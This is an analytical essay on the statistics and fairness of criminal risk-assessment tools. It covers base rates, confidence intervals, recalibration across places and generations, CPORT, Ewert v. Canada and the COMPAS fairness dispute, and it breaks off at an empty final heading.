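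Unrecorded violence is a more serious problem. Only about one violent offence in five leads to an arrest, based on the earlier figures for reporting (two in five) and arrest (roughly half). If a different person committed each offence, a rearrest rate of 3% would mean that 15% of people were violent, and a tool would need a likelihood ratio of only 5.7. That is an extreme case, because one person often commits several offences and victims are probably more likely to report the most serious ones. The tools' error rates for violence that the police never hear about are also unknown. Pollanen's limit is therefore well supported for violent rearrest but less certain for violence itself.

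The 50% target is also open to argument. By the formula for setting cut-offs, detaining people with a 12% risk is worthwhile if a missed violent offence is more than about seven times as bad as an unnecessary detention. Some people will think it is. Pollanen replies that American law seems to require more. Federal law requires "clear and convincing evidence" of dangerousness, a standard that judges in a survey put at about 75%. Reaching 75% from a base rate of 3% would take a likelihood ratio of 97. Pollanen offers these standards as comparisons, since the law does not state a minimum probability for detention. A milder response, such as closer supervision, needs less certainty.

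Desmarais, Monahan and Austin reject the argument that violence is too rare to predict. They note that tools predict violent rearrest much better than chance, and that judges will estimate the danger anyway, often within minutes and without help. Both points are compatible with Pollanen's, because a tool can rank people better than chance and better than a judge even when most of its "high risk" ratings are wrong.

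Judges who detain people for fear of violence also need a likelihood ratio of 32 to be right half the time. Abolishing the tools would not remove this problem, so it is mainly an argument against detaining people on a prediction of rare violence, whether a judge or a tool makes it. Low base rates can also help the defence. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin observe that a lawyer can cite validation studies to show how few released defendants are arrested for violence.

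Pollanen proposes printing the uncertainty on the report. For a tool with a likelihood ratio of about 4 and a base rate of about 3%, the notice would state that a flag is correct roughly one time in nine. The notice would need to use local figures, because at a base rate of 1% the same flag would be correct only one time in 25.

### Whether a group's rate applies to one person

Even an accurate rate describes a group, but a court has to decide about one person. In 2007 the psychologists Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke argued in the *British Journal of Psychiatry* that this makes actuarial scores nearly meaningless for individuals. They calculated 95% confidence intervals for two well-known tools, both for the risk groups and for individual members.

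They used Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions. For an observed rate p among n people, the limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

Suppose that 30 of the 100 men in a risk category reoffend. With p = 0.30 and n = 100, the formula puts the category's true rate between 22% and 40%. To get an interval for one man, Hart, Michie and Cooke set n to 1. The limits become 2% and 90%, a range that would be almost useless to a court.

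Statisticians objected to that last step. In the formula, n is the number of people whose outcomes the researchers observed, which was 100. Setting n to 1 describes a study of one man, which could not produce a rate of 30% because he either reoffends or does not. Peter Imrey and Philip Dawid concluded in 2015 that the argument was seriously mistaken. The range of uncertainty around the rate is 22% to 40%, whether a court applies the rate to one man or to 50.

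The individual interval also doesn't measure how good a tool is. When n is 1, it depends only on p, so a nearly perfect tool and a poor one that both gave a man 30% would have the same interval of 2% to 90%. Karl Hanson and Philip Howard made a similar objection in 2010. If such wide intervals ruled out risk estimates for individuals, they would equally rule out a doctor's estimate of a patient's chance of surviving an operation.

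The statistical replies seem right, but a group's average risk may not fit any of its members. The 100 men might consist of 50 with a risk of 10% and 50 with a risk of 50%, which average 30%. A tool with different items might separate the two halves. Equally accurate models can also give the same person different ratings, as Singh and Castillo found in Catalonia. "His risk is 30%" therefore means "30% of the men who resembled him on these items reoffended".

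This is a reason to look for relevant facts the tool leaves out, such as a recent stroke that has left the man unable to walk. It does not justify ignoring the 30% when there are no such facts, because a court that ignores it still has to assume another rate.

Detaining a man because of what other people did may also be unjust, and better statistics cannot answer that moral objection. The objection applies to unaided judgment too, since a judge who relies on experience is generalising from other defendants. A report can at least make clear whose behaviour the figure describes by stating how many of the men with this score reoffended and giving the range of 22% to 40%.

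## Using a tool on new populations and in later years

The weights in a risk-assessment tool reflect how strongly certain facts were associated with reoffending in one place during one period. Courts then use the tool elsewhere, sometimes for decades. Reoffending may be rarer in the new place, or an item may mean something different there. A conviction for possessing cannabis is less informative about a person where the police charge every user than where they ignore most. Record-keeping may also differ. If one region seals juvenile convictions and another does not, a man with two juvenile convictions has a clean record in the first but not in the second.

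### What recalibration can repair

Differences like these can spoil a tool's calibration, its ranking of people, or both. Suppose a tool sorts 300 people into three categories of 100 in the town where it was developed. Two other towns with half as much reoffending then adopt it.

| Category (100 people each) | Reoffenders in the home town | Reoffenders in Easton | Reoffenders in Weston |
|---|---|---|---|
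| Low | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Medium | 30 | 15 | 20 |
| High | 60 | 30 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

In both new towns the tool predicts 100 reoffenders and the records show 50. Halving every estimate, to 5%, 15% and 30%, corrects the total in both towns. In Easton it also makes all three estimates correct. In Weston, however, people in the low category reoffend at three times their new estimated rate, and people in the high category at half theirs. The tool ranks people in Weston no better than guessing would, and halving every estimate leaves the ranking unchanged.

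In practice, statisticians usually recalibrate on the log-odds scale:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds.

Changing the intercept a raises or lowers everyone's estimated risk, and changing the slope b spreads the estimates out or brings them closer together. As long as b is positive, people stay in the same order, so the AUC cannot change. Improving the ranking requires new weights or new items.

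OXREC's developers lowered everybody's score to fit Dutch reoffending rates. According to the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, the AUC was 0.68 in the Netherlands against 0.75 in Sweden, and the adjustment could not change that. The Inspectorate points out that the probation service could have re-estimated the weights from the data it had collected since 2018. That would probably have helped, although a lower AUC does not prove that the weights are wrong, because the AUC also falls when the people being ranked are more alike.

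### Three sex-offender tools in the Netherlands

The Dutch probation service uses three other tools for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. STATIC-99R is based mostly on fixed facts, such as past convictions, while STABLE-2007 covers risk factors that change slowly and ACUTE-2007 covers those that can change within days. North American researchers developed all three. The Inspectorate found no programming faults in them, but found little evidence that they work on the men the service assesses.

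Only STATIC-99R had a Dutch validation, and the service's files contained none for STABLE-2007 or ACUTE-2007. The STATIC-99R validation used data from 1995 to 2002 on prisoners and patients in care institutions. The AUC was 0.74, which is good for this kind of tool. But the researchers did not examine calibration, and the service also assesses suspects and men who have never been in custody.

The missing calibration matters because the software shows officers a category without a percentage. In the developers' documentation, "high" starts at a 19.6% risk on STATIC-99R, but on OXREC it starts at 30% for violence and 50% for any offence. An officer who sees "high" on both could easily think they mean the same thing. The true rates for STATIC-99R may be lower still, since its older version, Static-99, predicted almost twice as many reoffenders as the records showed in the large study mentioned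 earlier. Nobody has checked whether STATIC-99R similarly overestimates reoffending in the Netherlands.

The manuals also require a combined score when an officer uses more than one of the tools. The service's software does not calculate it, so officers have to combine the categories in their heads. The Inspectorate found 65 published judgments that mention STATIC-99R and 30 that mention STABLE-2007.

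### The dispute over CPORT

The Child Pornography Offender Risk Tool (CPORT) estimates whether a man convicted of a child pornography offence will commit another sexual offence. Experts often cite it at sentencing hearings in the United States, and Georgia uses it to decide which offenders go on the public register. The psychologists Nicholas Scurich and Daniel Krauss criticise this practice in a Scientific American opinion article, *A Widely Used Criminal Justice Algorithm For Assessing Child Pornography Recidivism*.

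The developers built CPORT from the records of 266 men who left custody in Ontario between 1993 and 2006. Within five years, 29 of them faced a new charge or conviction for a sexual offence. The developers then tested the scale on 80 more men from Ontario, 12 of whom reoffended. They found that the scores predicted reoffending when they included men with missing information, but not when they used only complete files. With 12 reoffenders, this result may be due to chance. A Spanish study had only six reoffenders, and 97% of its cases lacked some information.

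Scurich and Krauss quote CPORT's developers as saying that it is "defensible to use for assessing risk". The developers had earlier called it ready for use, with caution, while conceding that there was too little data to estimate reoffending rates reliably. This is a careful position, because a scale can rank men usefully before anyone knows the reoffending rate for each score. But without reliable rates, a judge should not be given a percentage.

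The American federal probation office then tested CPORT on 5,700 men who had left federal custody between 2010 and 2016, and the results weakened the claim about ranking as well. The office called the tool's prediction "mediocre", well short of what the developers had reported, and decided not to use CPORT to set levels of supervision. About 5% of the men were rearrested for a sexual offence within five years, compared with 11% of the Ontario group who were charged or convicted. An expert who quoted the Ontario rate to an American court would therefore have given about twice the rate recorded in the federal group.

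The federal test is far stronger evidence than the earlier studies because it included about 285 reoffenders (5% of 5,700). But it cannot show whether CPORT failed because it was used in a different country or because it was used years later. The Ontario men left custody before smartphones were common, and the scale has no item on internet access.

### Ewert v. Canada

Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner serving two life sentences, objected to five tools, including Static-99, that the Correctional Service of Canada used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Their developers had worked mostly with non-Indigenous people, and Ewert argued that nobody had shown the tools to be valid for Indigenous prisoners. Canadian law requires the service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about offenders is accurate.

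In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), seven of the nine Supreme Court of Canada judges held that the service had broken this duty. They reasoned that the duty covers test results because these are information about an offender. The service had known about the concerns for years and could have done the research, but kept using the tools without checking them. The other two judges dissented on this point. They read "information" as facts such as age or criminal record, and thought the law required the service only to record the scores correctly.

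All nine judges rejected Ewert's constitutional claims. He had not proved that the tools overestimated the risk of Indigenous prisoners, or that they worked so differently for this group that they were useless. The court therefore found only that the correctional service had failed to investigate the tools' accuracy, and left open whether they were inaccurate. It did not overturn any decision about Ewert. According to the court's plain-language summary, *Ewert v. Canada (Correctional Service)* (2018), he would still have to ask for judicial review of particular decisions.

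The government has since produced some of the missing evidence. Public Safety Canada's *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals* summarises a study that pooled five Canadian samples of men convicted of sexual offences, 653 of them Indigenous and 1,560 white. Over ten years, Static-99R had an AUC of 0.66 for Indigenous men and 0.72 for white men, and its predicted reoffending rates fitted the observed rates for Indigenous men well. Static-2002R, a related tool, had an AUC of 0.61 for Indigenous men and overestimated their reoffending. The researchers concluded that the evidence now justified using Static-99R with Indigenous men, but not Static-2002R. One of them, Karl Hanson, helped to develop Static-99, so an independent replication would be useful.

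In 2024 Mark Olver and colleagues published a wider review, commissioned by the prison service, of 91 studies of 22 tools. Most of the tools predicted at least acceptably for Indigenous people, but most also predicted less well for them than for others. Recalibration would not remove that difference, because the difference is in how well the tools rank people by risk.

In its *CSC Research Progress Overview* (2025), the Correctional Service of Canada reported that its researchers had retested the Custody Rating Scale, which helps to set a new prisoner's security level, and found it valid for Indigenous men and women. An outside panel of academics advised the researchers. *Criminal risk index validation for Indigenous and non-Indigenous men*, by Motiuk and Vuong, examined another of the service's scores, which uses 38 items about a person's criminal record. Neither tool was among the five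 that Ewert had challenged. The service was also preparing guidance to help staff consider a prisoner's Indigenous social history, and planned the first meeting of an Indigenous advisory circle for spring 2025. The overview, published seven years after the judgment, mentioned no finished tool designed for Indigenous prisoners.

### The same profile in a later generation

A tool can also become outdated in the place where it was built. In *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023) used data on 1,057 people who grew up in Chicago. They trained models on those born between 1979 and 1988 to predict arrest between ages 17 and 24, then applied the models to people born in the mid-1990s.

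One model used a few classic risk factors, such as sex, poverty and low self-control, and the other used 35 items. Both were well calibrated for the older group. For the younger group, the simpler model overestimated the chance of arrest by 89% and the larger one by 56%. A younger person given a 40% risk by the simpler model therefore had a real risk of about 21%. The overestimate appeared among Black, Latino and white participants.

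Court tools rely more heavily on criminal records than these models did. Neil, Sampson and Nagin (2021) had asked in *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories* whether such records might correct the problem. When Montana and colleagues added arrests at ages 17 and 18 and predicted arrest from 19 to 24, the overestimates shrank but remained at about 67% and 35%.

Lowering everyone's estimate would not be enough, because some of the weights had changed too. Having a caregiver who was a first-generation immigrant was associated with a lower risk of arrest in the older group but a higher risk in the younger one. Montana and colleagues also trained models on the younger group and compared the rankings. Of the people the old models put in the riskiest quarter, the new models put only 53% there on average.

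That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of social change. Montana and colleagues compared the 53% overlap with overlaps of 65% to 98% between different types of model trained on the older group. But those models had all learned from the same people, while the old and new models had learned from different people. Models trained on two small samples from a single generation would also rank people somewhat differently. Training two models on separate halves of the older group would have given a fairer benchmark. The larger model's AUC fell only from 0.73 to 0.71. The evidence that calibration got worse is much stronger than the evidence that ranking did.

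The participants were also a cross-section of Chicago's young people rather than defendants. Montana and colleagues call for the same test on people with arrest or conviction records. Sampson, a co-author of both studies, repeated the warning in *Criminal Risk Assessment and the Character Trap* (2026), using the same Chicago findings.

An earlier analysis of these data attributed the fall in arrests about equally to changes in behaviour and changes in policing. A tool that overestimates arrests may therefore overestimate offending by a smaller amount. Many of the trends have since levelled off or reversed, so a tool trained when arrests were at their lowest could instead underestimate the next generation's risk. Montana and colleagues recommend giving recent cases more weight and updating tools often. Until 2020, New York City used a tool dating from 2003 to predict missed court dates.

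### When bail reform changes the risk

A policy change can make a tool's data obsolete much faster than generational change does. Koepke and Robinson (2018), in *Danger Ahead*, argue that this happens when a court adopts a risk-assessment tool as part of a bail reform, which may also introduce text reminders of court dates or help with transport. The tool's data come from defendants who had no such help, so it will overstate the risk of those who do. Koepke and Robinson call the results "zombie predictions".

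Suppose 200 of every 1,000 released defendants used to miss court, and reminders now prevent 50 of these absences. A tool trained on the old records will still predict a rate of 20%, although the actual rate is now 15%. The tool may also rank defendants less accurately, because reminders help people who forget but not people who intend to flee. An item that mainly identified forgetful defendants will therefore lose much of its predictive value.

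Reform can also increase the share of released defendants who miss court, if judges start to release people they would once have detained and those people are riskier in ways that the files do not record. Koepke and Robinson's argument is therefore stronger for reforms that add practical help than for those that mainly increase the number of people released. A court can learn the net effect by comparing predictions with outcomes after the reform.

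### When the local sample is too small

Scurich and Krauss want courts to stop using any tool that has not been validated locally. Many places could not do this validation. By the rule of thumb of 100 reoffenders, a county that releases 300 people a year, 10% of whom reoffend, would need more than three years of releases, plus a follow-up period. By then the data might be out of date. Scurich and Krauss also favour tools developed on local data, but CPORT began as a local tool in Ontario, and a small county would have even fewer cases than Ontario had.

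A small sample can make a tool look better or worse than it is. The unfavourable Canadian result for Static-2002R came from 101 Indigenous men. If about 20 of them reoffended, the uncertainty around the AUC of 0.61 would run from roughly 0.47 to 0.75. The tool might predict no better than chance for Indigenous men, or it might work as well as it does for white men. Public Safety Canada acknowledges that more research could reverse its conclusion.

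Even so, a sample too small for a full validation can reveal a large error in calibration. Suppose that a tool gives 200 people an average risk of 30% and 40 of them reoffend. By Wilson's formula, the true rate is probably between 15% and 26%, so the tool almost certainly overestimates their risk. The same sample gives a much less precise estimate of how well the tool ranks people by risk. If the AUC were 0.65, the true value could be between about 0.55 and 0.75.

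An agency in this position can correct the overall level and leave the weights alone, since one number needs far less data than a dozen. It can also correct the level only part of the way, by treating the original rate as if it came from a certain number of local cases. If the agency counts an original rate of 30% as 100 cases, and 10 of its own 50 people reoffend, the combined estimate is

(30 + 10) / (100 + 50) = 27%.

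With 100 reoffenders among 500 local people, the estimate would drop to 22%, because the agency's own data now outweigh the data from elsewhere. The weight of 100 given to the outside data reflects how similar the agency thinks the two places are, and the agency should choose it before seeing the results.

Several small agencies can also pool their cases, as the Canadian researchers did. The pooled figure might hide a place like Weston, so the agencies should also compare the sites, even if each comparison is rough. If a group is too small for any of this, the report to the court can state that nobody has tested the tool on people like the defendant and leave out the percentage.

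## Errors that fall more heavily on some groups

A tool can be roughly equally accurate for two groups and still make different kinds of mistakes. It may wrongly flag many people in one group who never reoffend, and miss many in the other who do. This pattern started a dispute in 2016 over the commercial tool COMPAS. Researchers still disagree about which errors a fair tool should equalise.

### ProPublica's case against COMPAS

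COMPAS, then sold by Northpointe, gives people risk scores from 1 to 10. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. In *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) compared two people arrested there for petty theft. Brisha Borden, who is Black, was 18, had four juvenile misdemeanours and scored 8. Vernon Prater, who is white, was 41, had convictions for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, and scored 3. Two years later, Prater was in prison for a new theft and Borden had no new charges.

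Two cases can't establish a pattern, and age may explain this pair better than race does. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, age was the strongest predictor of a higher score. Defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely to get a higher score as middle-aged defendants with similar records.

ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of 18,610 people scored in 2013 and 2014, kept only those assessed before trial, and searched public records for new offences within two years. It treated a score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels "medium" or "high", as a prediction of reoffending. The table covers the Black and white defendants among the 7,214 people in its analysis of errors.

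| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Correct ratings | 64% | 67% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed the false positive and false negative rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low score.

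### Northpointe's answer

Northpointe replied that ProPublica had neglected the base rates and that the relevant measure was how often a given rating turned out to be wrong. By that measure, COMPAS treated the two groups about equally. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants did not reoffend.

Northpointe also objected that ProPublica had merged the "medium" and "high" categories. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answers this well by counting only "high" scores. Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as white ones to get one, so merging the categories had not created the gap.

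In its reply, ProPublica also misinterpreted its likelihood ratios, which were 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. It inferred that, among defendants with higher scores, white defendants were more likely to reoffend than Black defendants, but its own table shows the opposite. A likelihood ratio has to be multiplied by the group's overall odds of reoffending, which were 1.06 to 1 for Black defendants and 0.65 to 1 for white defendants. A higher score therefore meant a 63% chance of reoffending for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants.

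After adjusting for age, sex, past offences, current charge and later reoffending, ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher COMPAS score. This does not show that COMPAS responds to race itself, because the groups may differ on other items in the tool for which ProPublica had no data.

*False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, published by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp in September 2016, reanalyzed data on 5,278 of the defendants. It applied a standard from educational and psychological testing, under which a test is biased if the same score predicts different outcomes in different groups. Under this standard, a difference in average scores does not by itself show bias.

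| COMPAS category | Black defendants rearrested | White defendants rearrested |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 29% |
| Medium | 56% | 53% |
| High | 75% | 73% |

By this standard COMPAS had little racial bias, and the small differences favoured Black defendants, who were rearrested slightly more often than white defendants in the same risk category. Flores and colleagues also criticised ProPublica for testing the tool on defendants awaiting trial, when Northpointe had designed these scales for people on probation or parole. That criticism is fair, but it applies at least as much to Broward County, which was using the scales on these defendants.

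### A mistake in the Broward data

ProPublica's data also contained a mistake that neither side noticed at the time. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had applied its two-year rule to only some of the defendants. It dropped people with less than two years of records if they had not reoffended, but kept them if they had. Applying the rule to everyone lowered the two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The Catalan training data described earlier had a similar flaw.

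The correction hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates, but the positive predictive value falls with the base rate, as in the earlier example of rare violence. If the error rates stay the same, the correction lowers the positive predictive value for all defendants together from 61% to about 52%. ProPublica's main finding still holds, but COMPAS's higher-risk ratings were wrong more often than either side had thought.

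The data have smaller problems too. ProPublica matched people to court records by name and date of birth and found errors in 3.75% of a sample of 400 cases. Bao and colleagues argued in 2021 that errors and measurement biases make such datasets poor benchmarks for new fairness methods, especially when researchers know little about how courts work.

### Why the two measures conflict

Both sides had described the same table correctly, and a short derivation shows why their measures had to disagree. Take a group of N people with a base rate of p. It contains pN reoffenders, and the tool flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. If PPV is the positive predictive value, every correct flag comes with (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the number of non-reoffenders, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate:

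FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR).

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016) used this formula to explain the COMPAS dispute. If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV and FNR, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40% in each of two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
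| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Non-reoffenders | 500 | 700 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 200 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

If a court required a false positive rate of 17% in Group A as well, the tool could wrongly flag only 86 people there. To keep the PPV at 60%, it could correctly flag only 129 of the 500 reoffenders and would miss the other 371, or 74%. Equalizing the false positive rates would therefore leave the groups with unequal shares of missed reoffenders.

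According to the formula, the difference in base rates accounts for most of the gap in false positive rates in Broward County. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and FNR for white defendants as for Black defendants, the false positive rate would have been 45% for Black defendants and 27% for white defendants. The actual rates were 45% and 23%.

Even though some gap was unavoidable, it can still do harm. Suppose a court jails everyone with a higher-risk rating for 30 days and releases everyone else. With ProPublica's error rates, among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants spend an average of 13.5 days in jail and white defendants 7.0 days. Chouldechova also found that the gap persisted among people charged with misdemeanours who had few prior offences, so long criminal records do not fully explain it.

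### A theorem about probabilities

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give probabilities. They considered three requirements:

- the probabilities are calibrated within each group;
- people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups;
- people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

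A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

The reason is simple. Let x be the average score of reoffenders in a group and y the average score of non-reoffenders. The average score of the whole group is px + (1 − p)y, and calibration requires this to equal the base rate p. Solving for y gives

y = (1 − x) × p / (1 − p).

When a risk tool's average score in each group equals that group's reoffending rate, and reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, a difference in reoffending rates means that non-reoffenders' average scores must also differ. For example, if reoffenders average 60% in both groups and the reoffending rates are 50% and 30%, non-reoffenders average 40% and 17%. The exception is a tool that is never wrong, which scores every reoffender at 100% and every non-reoffender at zero.

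Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a tool can nearly meet all three requirements only if it is close to one of the two exceptions. The result applies equally to judges who estimate probabilities without a tool. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reported such findings at the end of 2016.

### Equal error rates or one cut-off

Supporters of equal error rates focus on the people who would not have reoffended. These people have done nothing to deserve a higher score, so it seems unfair that their chance of being wrongly rated high-risk should depend on their race. To equalise the rates, a court would normally need a different cut-off for each group. For example, it might detain white defendants who score above 4 but Black defendants only if they score above 6.

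In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) argue for a single cut-off for all defendants. If cut-offs differ by race, a court may release a Black defendant and detain a white defendant who is just as risky. American courts would probably subject such a rule to "strict scrutiny", their most demanding test for laws that classify people by race. A single cut-off also prevents the most crime for a given number of detentions, because the court detains the people with the highest risk.

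To estimate how much the choice of detention rule would affect crime, one study trained its own model on 3,377 Broward defendants and assumed that the court would detain 30% of them. It then compared the best single cut-off with the best rules that met various fairness requirements.

| Requirement | Share of detainees whom a single cut-off would release | Estimated increase in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
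| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

These increases are in arrests for violence among released defendants. If there would otherwise be 50 such arrests, a 9% increase means four or five more. The single cut-off also has a drawback, because it detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who were not arrested for violence, the shares were 32% and 14%.

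The estimates are also less certain than they look. Corbett-Davies and colleagues seem to have repeated ProPublica's mistake, because they required two years of records only for people without a violent arrest. Their figures also assume that a court detains 30% of defendants, and a court that detained 5% would face a different trade-off.

A single cut-off does not guarantee fair treatment either, as an example from Corbett-Davies and colleagues shows. Suppose that 20% of both Black and white defendants reoffend, and that the court detains anybody with a risk above 30%. The tool's designer uses prior arrests to sort Black defendants into groups with risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but gives every white defendant a risk of 20%. All of these probabilities are calibrated, yet everyone the court detains is Black. Corbett-Davies and colleagues know of no organisation that has done this deliberately,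 but a careless choice of items could have a similar effect. An evaluation therefore has to examine which information the tool leaves out, as well as whether it is calibrated.

As with the choice of a cut-off, the answer may depend on what follows a high rating. If it leads to drug treatment or help with housing rather than jail, the people the tool misses lose out, and in Broward County these were disproportionately white. A court can also reduce the harm without settling the argument, for example by detaining fewer people or by replacing jail with supervision. A developer with several equally accurate models can choose the one with the smallest gaps between groups.

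### Has the cost of fairness been overstated?

A third position is to distrust the base rates, since uneven policing can distort them while leaving a tool calibrated, as in the earlier example of the two towns. The true base rates might be nearly equal, and then the conflict between the measures would largely disappear. This is more plausible for drug offences than for violence, since the arrest data discussed earlier seem to exaggerate racial differences for the first but not the second.

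In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (August 2026), Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that a fairness requirement may make a tool worse at predicting rearrest without making it worse at predicting crime, and could even correct for biased policing. This reasoning is sound but limited. They try to support it with three analyses of the Broward data.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai estimate how much race affects the COMPAS score. Using three methods for comparing otherwise similar people, they found that Black defendants scored 12% to 19% higher than others. They describe this as a causal effect that remains after controlling for criminal history, but the variables they list do not include prior arrests or convictions. A difference in criminal records could therefore explain the whole gap. They also pool COMPAS's scores for reoffending, violence and missed court dates, which measure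 different things.

In the second analysis, they trained an ordinary statistical model to imitate the scores. COMPAS had rated Black defendants high risk 2.1 times as often as other defendants, and in the model's predictions the ratio rose to 2.7. They conclude that such models amplify bias. But a yes-or-no prediction can exaggerate almost any difference. Suppose COMPAS rates 60% of one neighbourhood and 30% of another high risk. A model given only the neighbourhood will match COMPAS most often if it rates everybody in the first high risk and nobody in the second. The result therefore shows that a model imitating COMPAS can exaggerate its disparities, but not that COMPAS exaggerates disparities in arrests.

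The third analysis imposes fairness requirements on models and checks the results against actual rearrests. It uses data that avoid ProPublica's two-year mistake. The table adds up the published counts for 1,244 people, of whom 441 reoffended. (In those counts, "positive" has to mean low risk, as it does in the article's conclusion.)

| | Before requiring equal high-risk rates | After | Before requiring equal error rates | After |
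|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 300 | 23 | 431 | 219 |
| Reoffenders missed | 231 | 421 | 151 | 261 |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 90 | 3 | 141 | 39 |
| Correct ratings | 923 | 820 | 952 | 944 |

The model with equal high-risk rates equalizes them by rating almost nobody high risk. It misses 95% of reoffenders and is hardly more accurate than rating everybody low risk, which would be correct for 803 people.

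Under the second requirement, the model mainly becomes more lenient. It misses 110 more reoffenders and wrongly flags 102 fewer people, so the number of correct ratings barely changes. The error rates also remain unequal. Among people who did not reoffend, the model wrongly flags 7.5% of Black defendants and 2.7% of others, compared with 27% and 10% before, so Black defendants are still almost three times as likely to be wrongly flagged. Raising the cut-off for everybody might have achieved much the same. Corbett-Davies and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the number of detentions fixed.

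The results for Hispanic defendants are also doubtful. The published counts classify 731 of the 1,244 people, or 59%, as Hispanic. In ProPublica's similar sample, people who were neither Black nor white made up only 14%, so the "Hispanic" group probably also includes Black defendants. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019), a separate study of Hispanic defendants in the same data, refers to evidence of disparate impact in its full title.

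None of the three analyses measures how many offences people committed. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai note that their gap of 12% to 19% is similar to the gap of about 11% that another study found in pretrial detention, but neither figure measures how far arrests differ from actual offending. If the problem is that police overlook white offenders, the remedy would be to raise some white defendants' scores, but these models lowered the ratings of both groups.

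Cofone and Khern-am-nuai are right that failing to predict a rearrest does not always mean missing a danger, because COMPAS's definition of reoffending includes misdemeanours. Their article shows that it is hard to measure how much safety is lost by making scores fairer when the outcome is rearrest, but it does not show that the loss is small.

### Why leaving out race is not enough

COMPAS does not use race as an input, and neither did the model that Corbett-Davies and colleagues trained. That model still led to a detention rate of 40% for one racial group and 18% for another. Adding race did not improve its predictions, which suggests that the other inputs already contained most of the relevant information.

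Some of those items act as partial proxies for race. Suppose that a county has equal numbers of Black and white defendants, and that police patrols make the rearrest rate of Black defendants ten percentage points higher than that of white defendants with the same record. In the north of the county 80% of defendants are Black, and in the south 20% are, so the rearrest rate is six points higher in the north. A tool that uses address but not race will therefore add six points to the risk of every defendant who lives there. This raises Black defendants' scores by an average of 4.8 points and white defendants' by 1.2. The tool thus reproduces 3.6 points of the ten-point disparity, and it also raises the scores of white northerners by six points.

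A developer could drop the address from a tool, but dropping criminal history would remove one of its best predictors. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite a study of the PCRA, the federal supervision tool, in which criminal history accounted for 66% of the racial difference in scores. Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp, who conducted the study, did not regard criminal history as a proxy for race. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that past policing shaped those records. Both views can be partly right, because a conviction can reflect both real offending and a greater chance of being caught.

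Leaving out race can also make a tool less accurate for a minority. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give the example of stable housing, which might predict reoffending less well for minority defendants than for white ones. A tool without race must give housing the same weight for everyone, and that weight will mostly fit the larger group. One solution is to use race during development to find items that predict reoffending in both groups, and then leave it out of the finished score. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman has argued that American law probably allows this.

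### Why ignoring sex overstates women's risk

Ignoring a trait such as sex can lead a tool to overstate one group's risk. Women generally reoffend less often than men with similar records. Suppose a tool's data include 800 men and 200 women with the same answers to every question, and that 50% of the men and 35% of the women reoffend. A tool that ignores sex gives all of them a risk of 47%, which is 3 points too low for the men and 12 points too high for the women. The error is larger for women because the data include fewer of them.

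ProPublica estimated that 61.2% of men with a "high" COMPAS score in Broward County reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women with the same rating. The score therefore overstated women's risk relative to men's. The county did not use the separate version that Northpointe offered for women. On the violence scale, by contrast, women were less likely than comparable men to get a higher score.

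Skeem, Monahan and Lowenkamp concluded in a 2016 paper, subtitled "The Cost of Treating Women Like Men", that the PCRA overestimated women's risk. Chouldechova, who cites this work, notes that early tests of COMPAS and the PCRA found predictive bias by sex but not by race.

This complicates the argument for one cut-off. If a court uses the invented tool and detains everybody who scores above 45%, it will detain women whose real risk is 35% alongside men whose real risk is 50%. The tool has to take sex into account to hold both sexes to the same standard of risk. A man could then object that he scored higher than a woman with an identical record. Whether the law should allow that is a separate question, but if a court rejects sex as an input, women will probably bear most of the resulting error.

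### What to publish for each group

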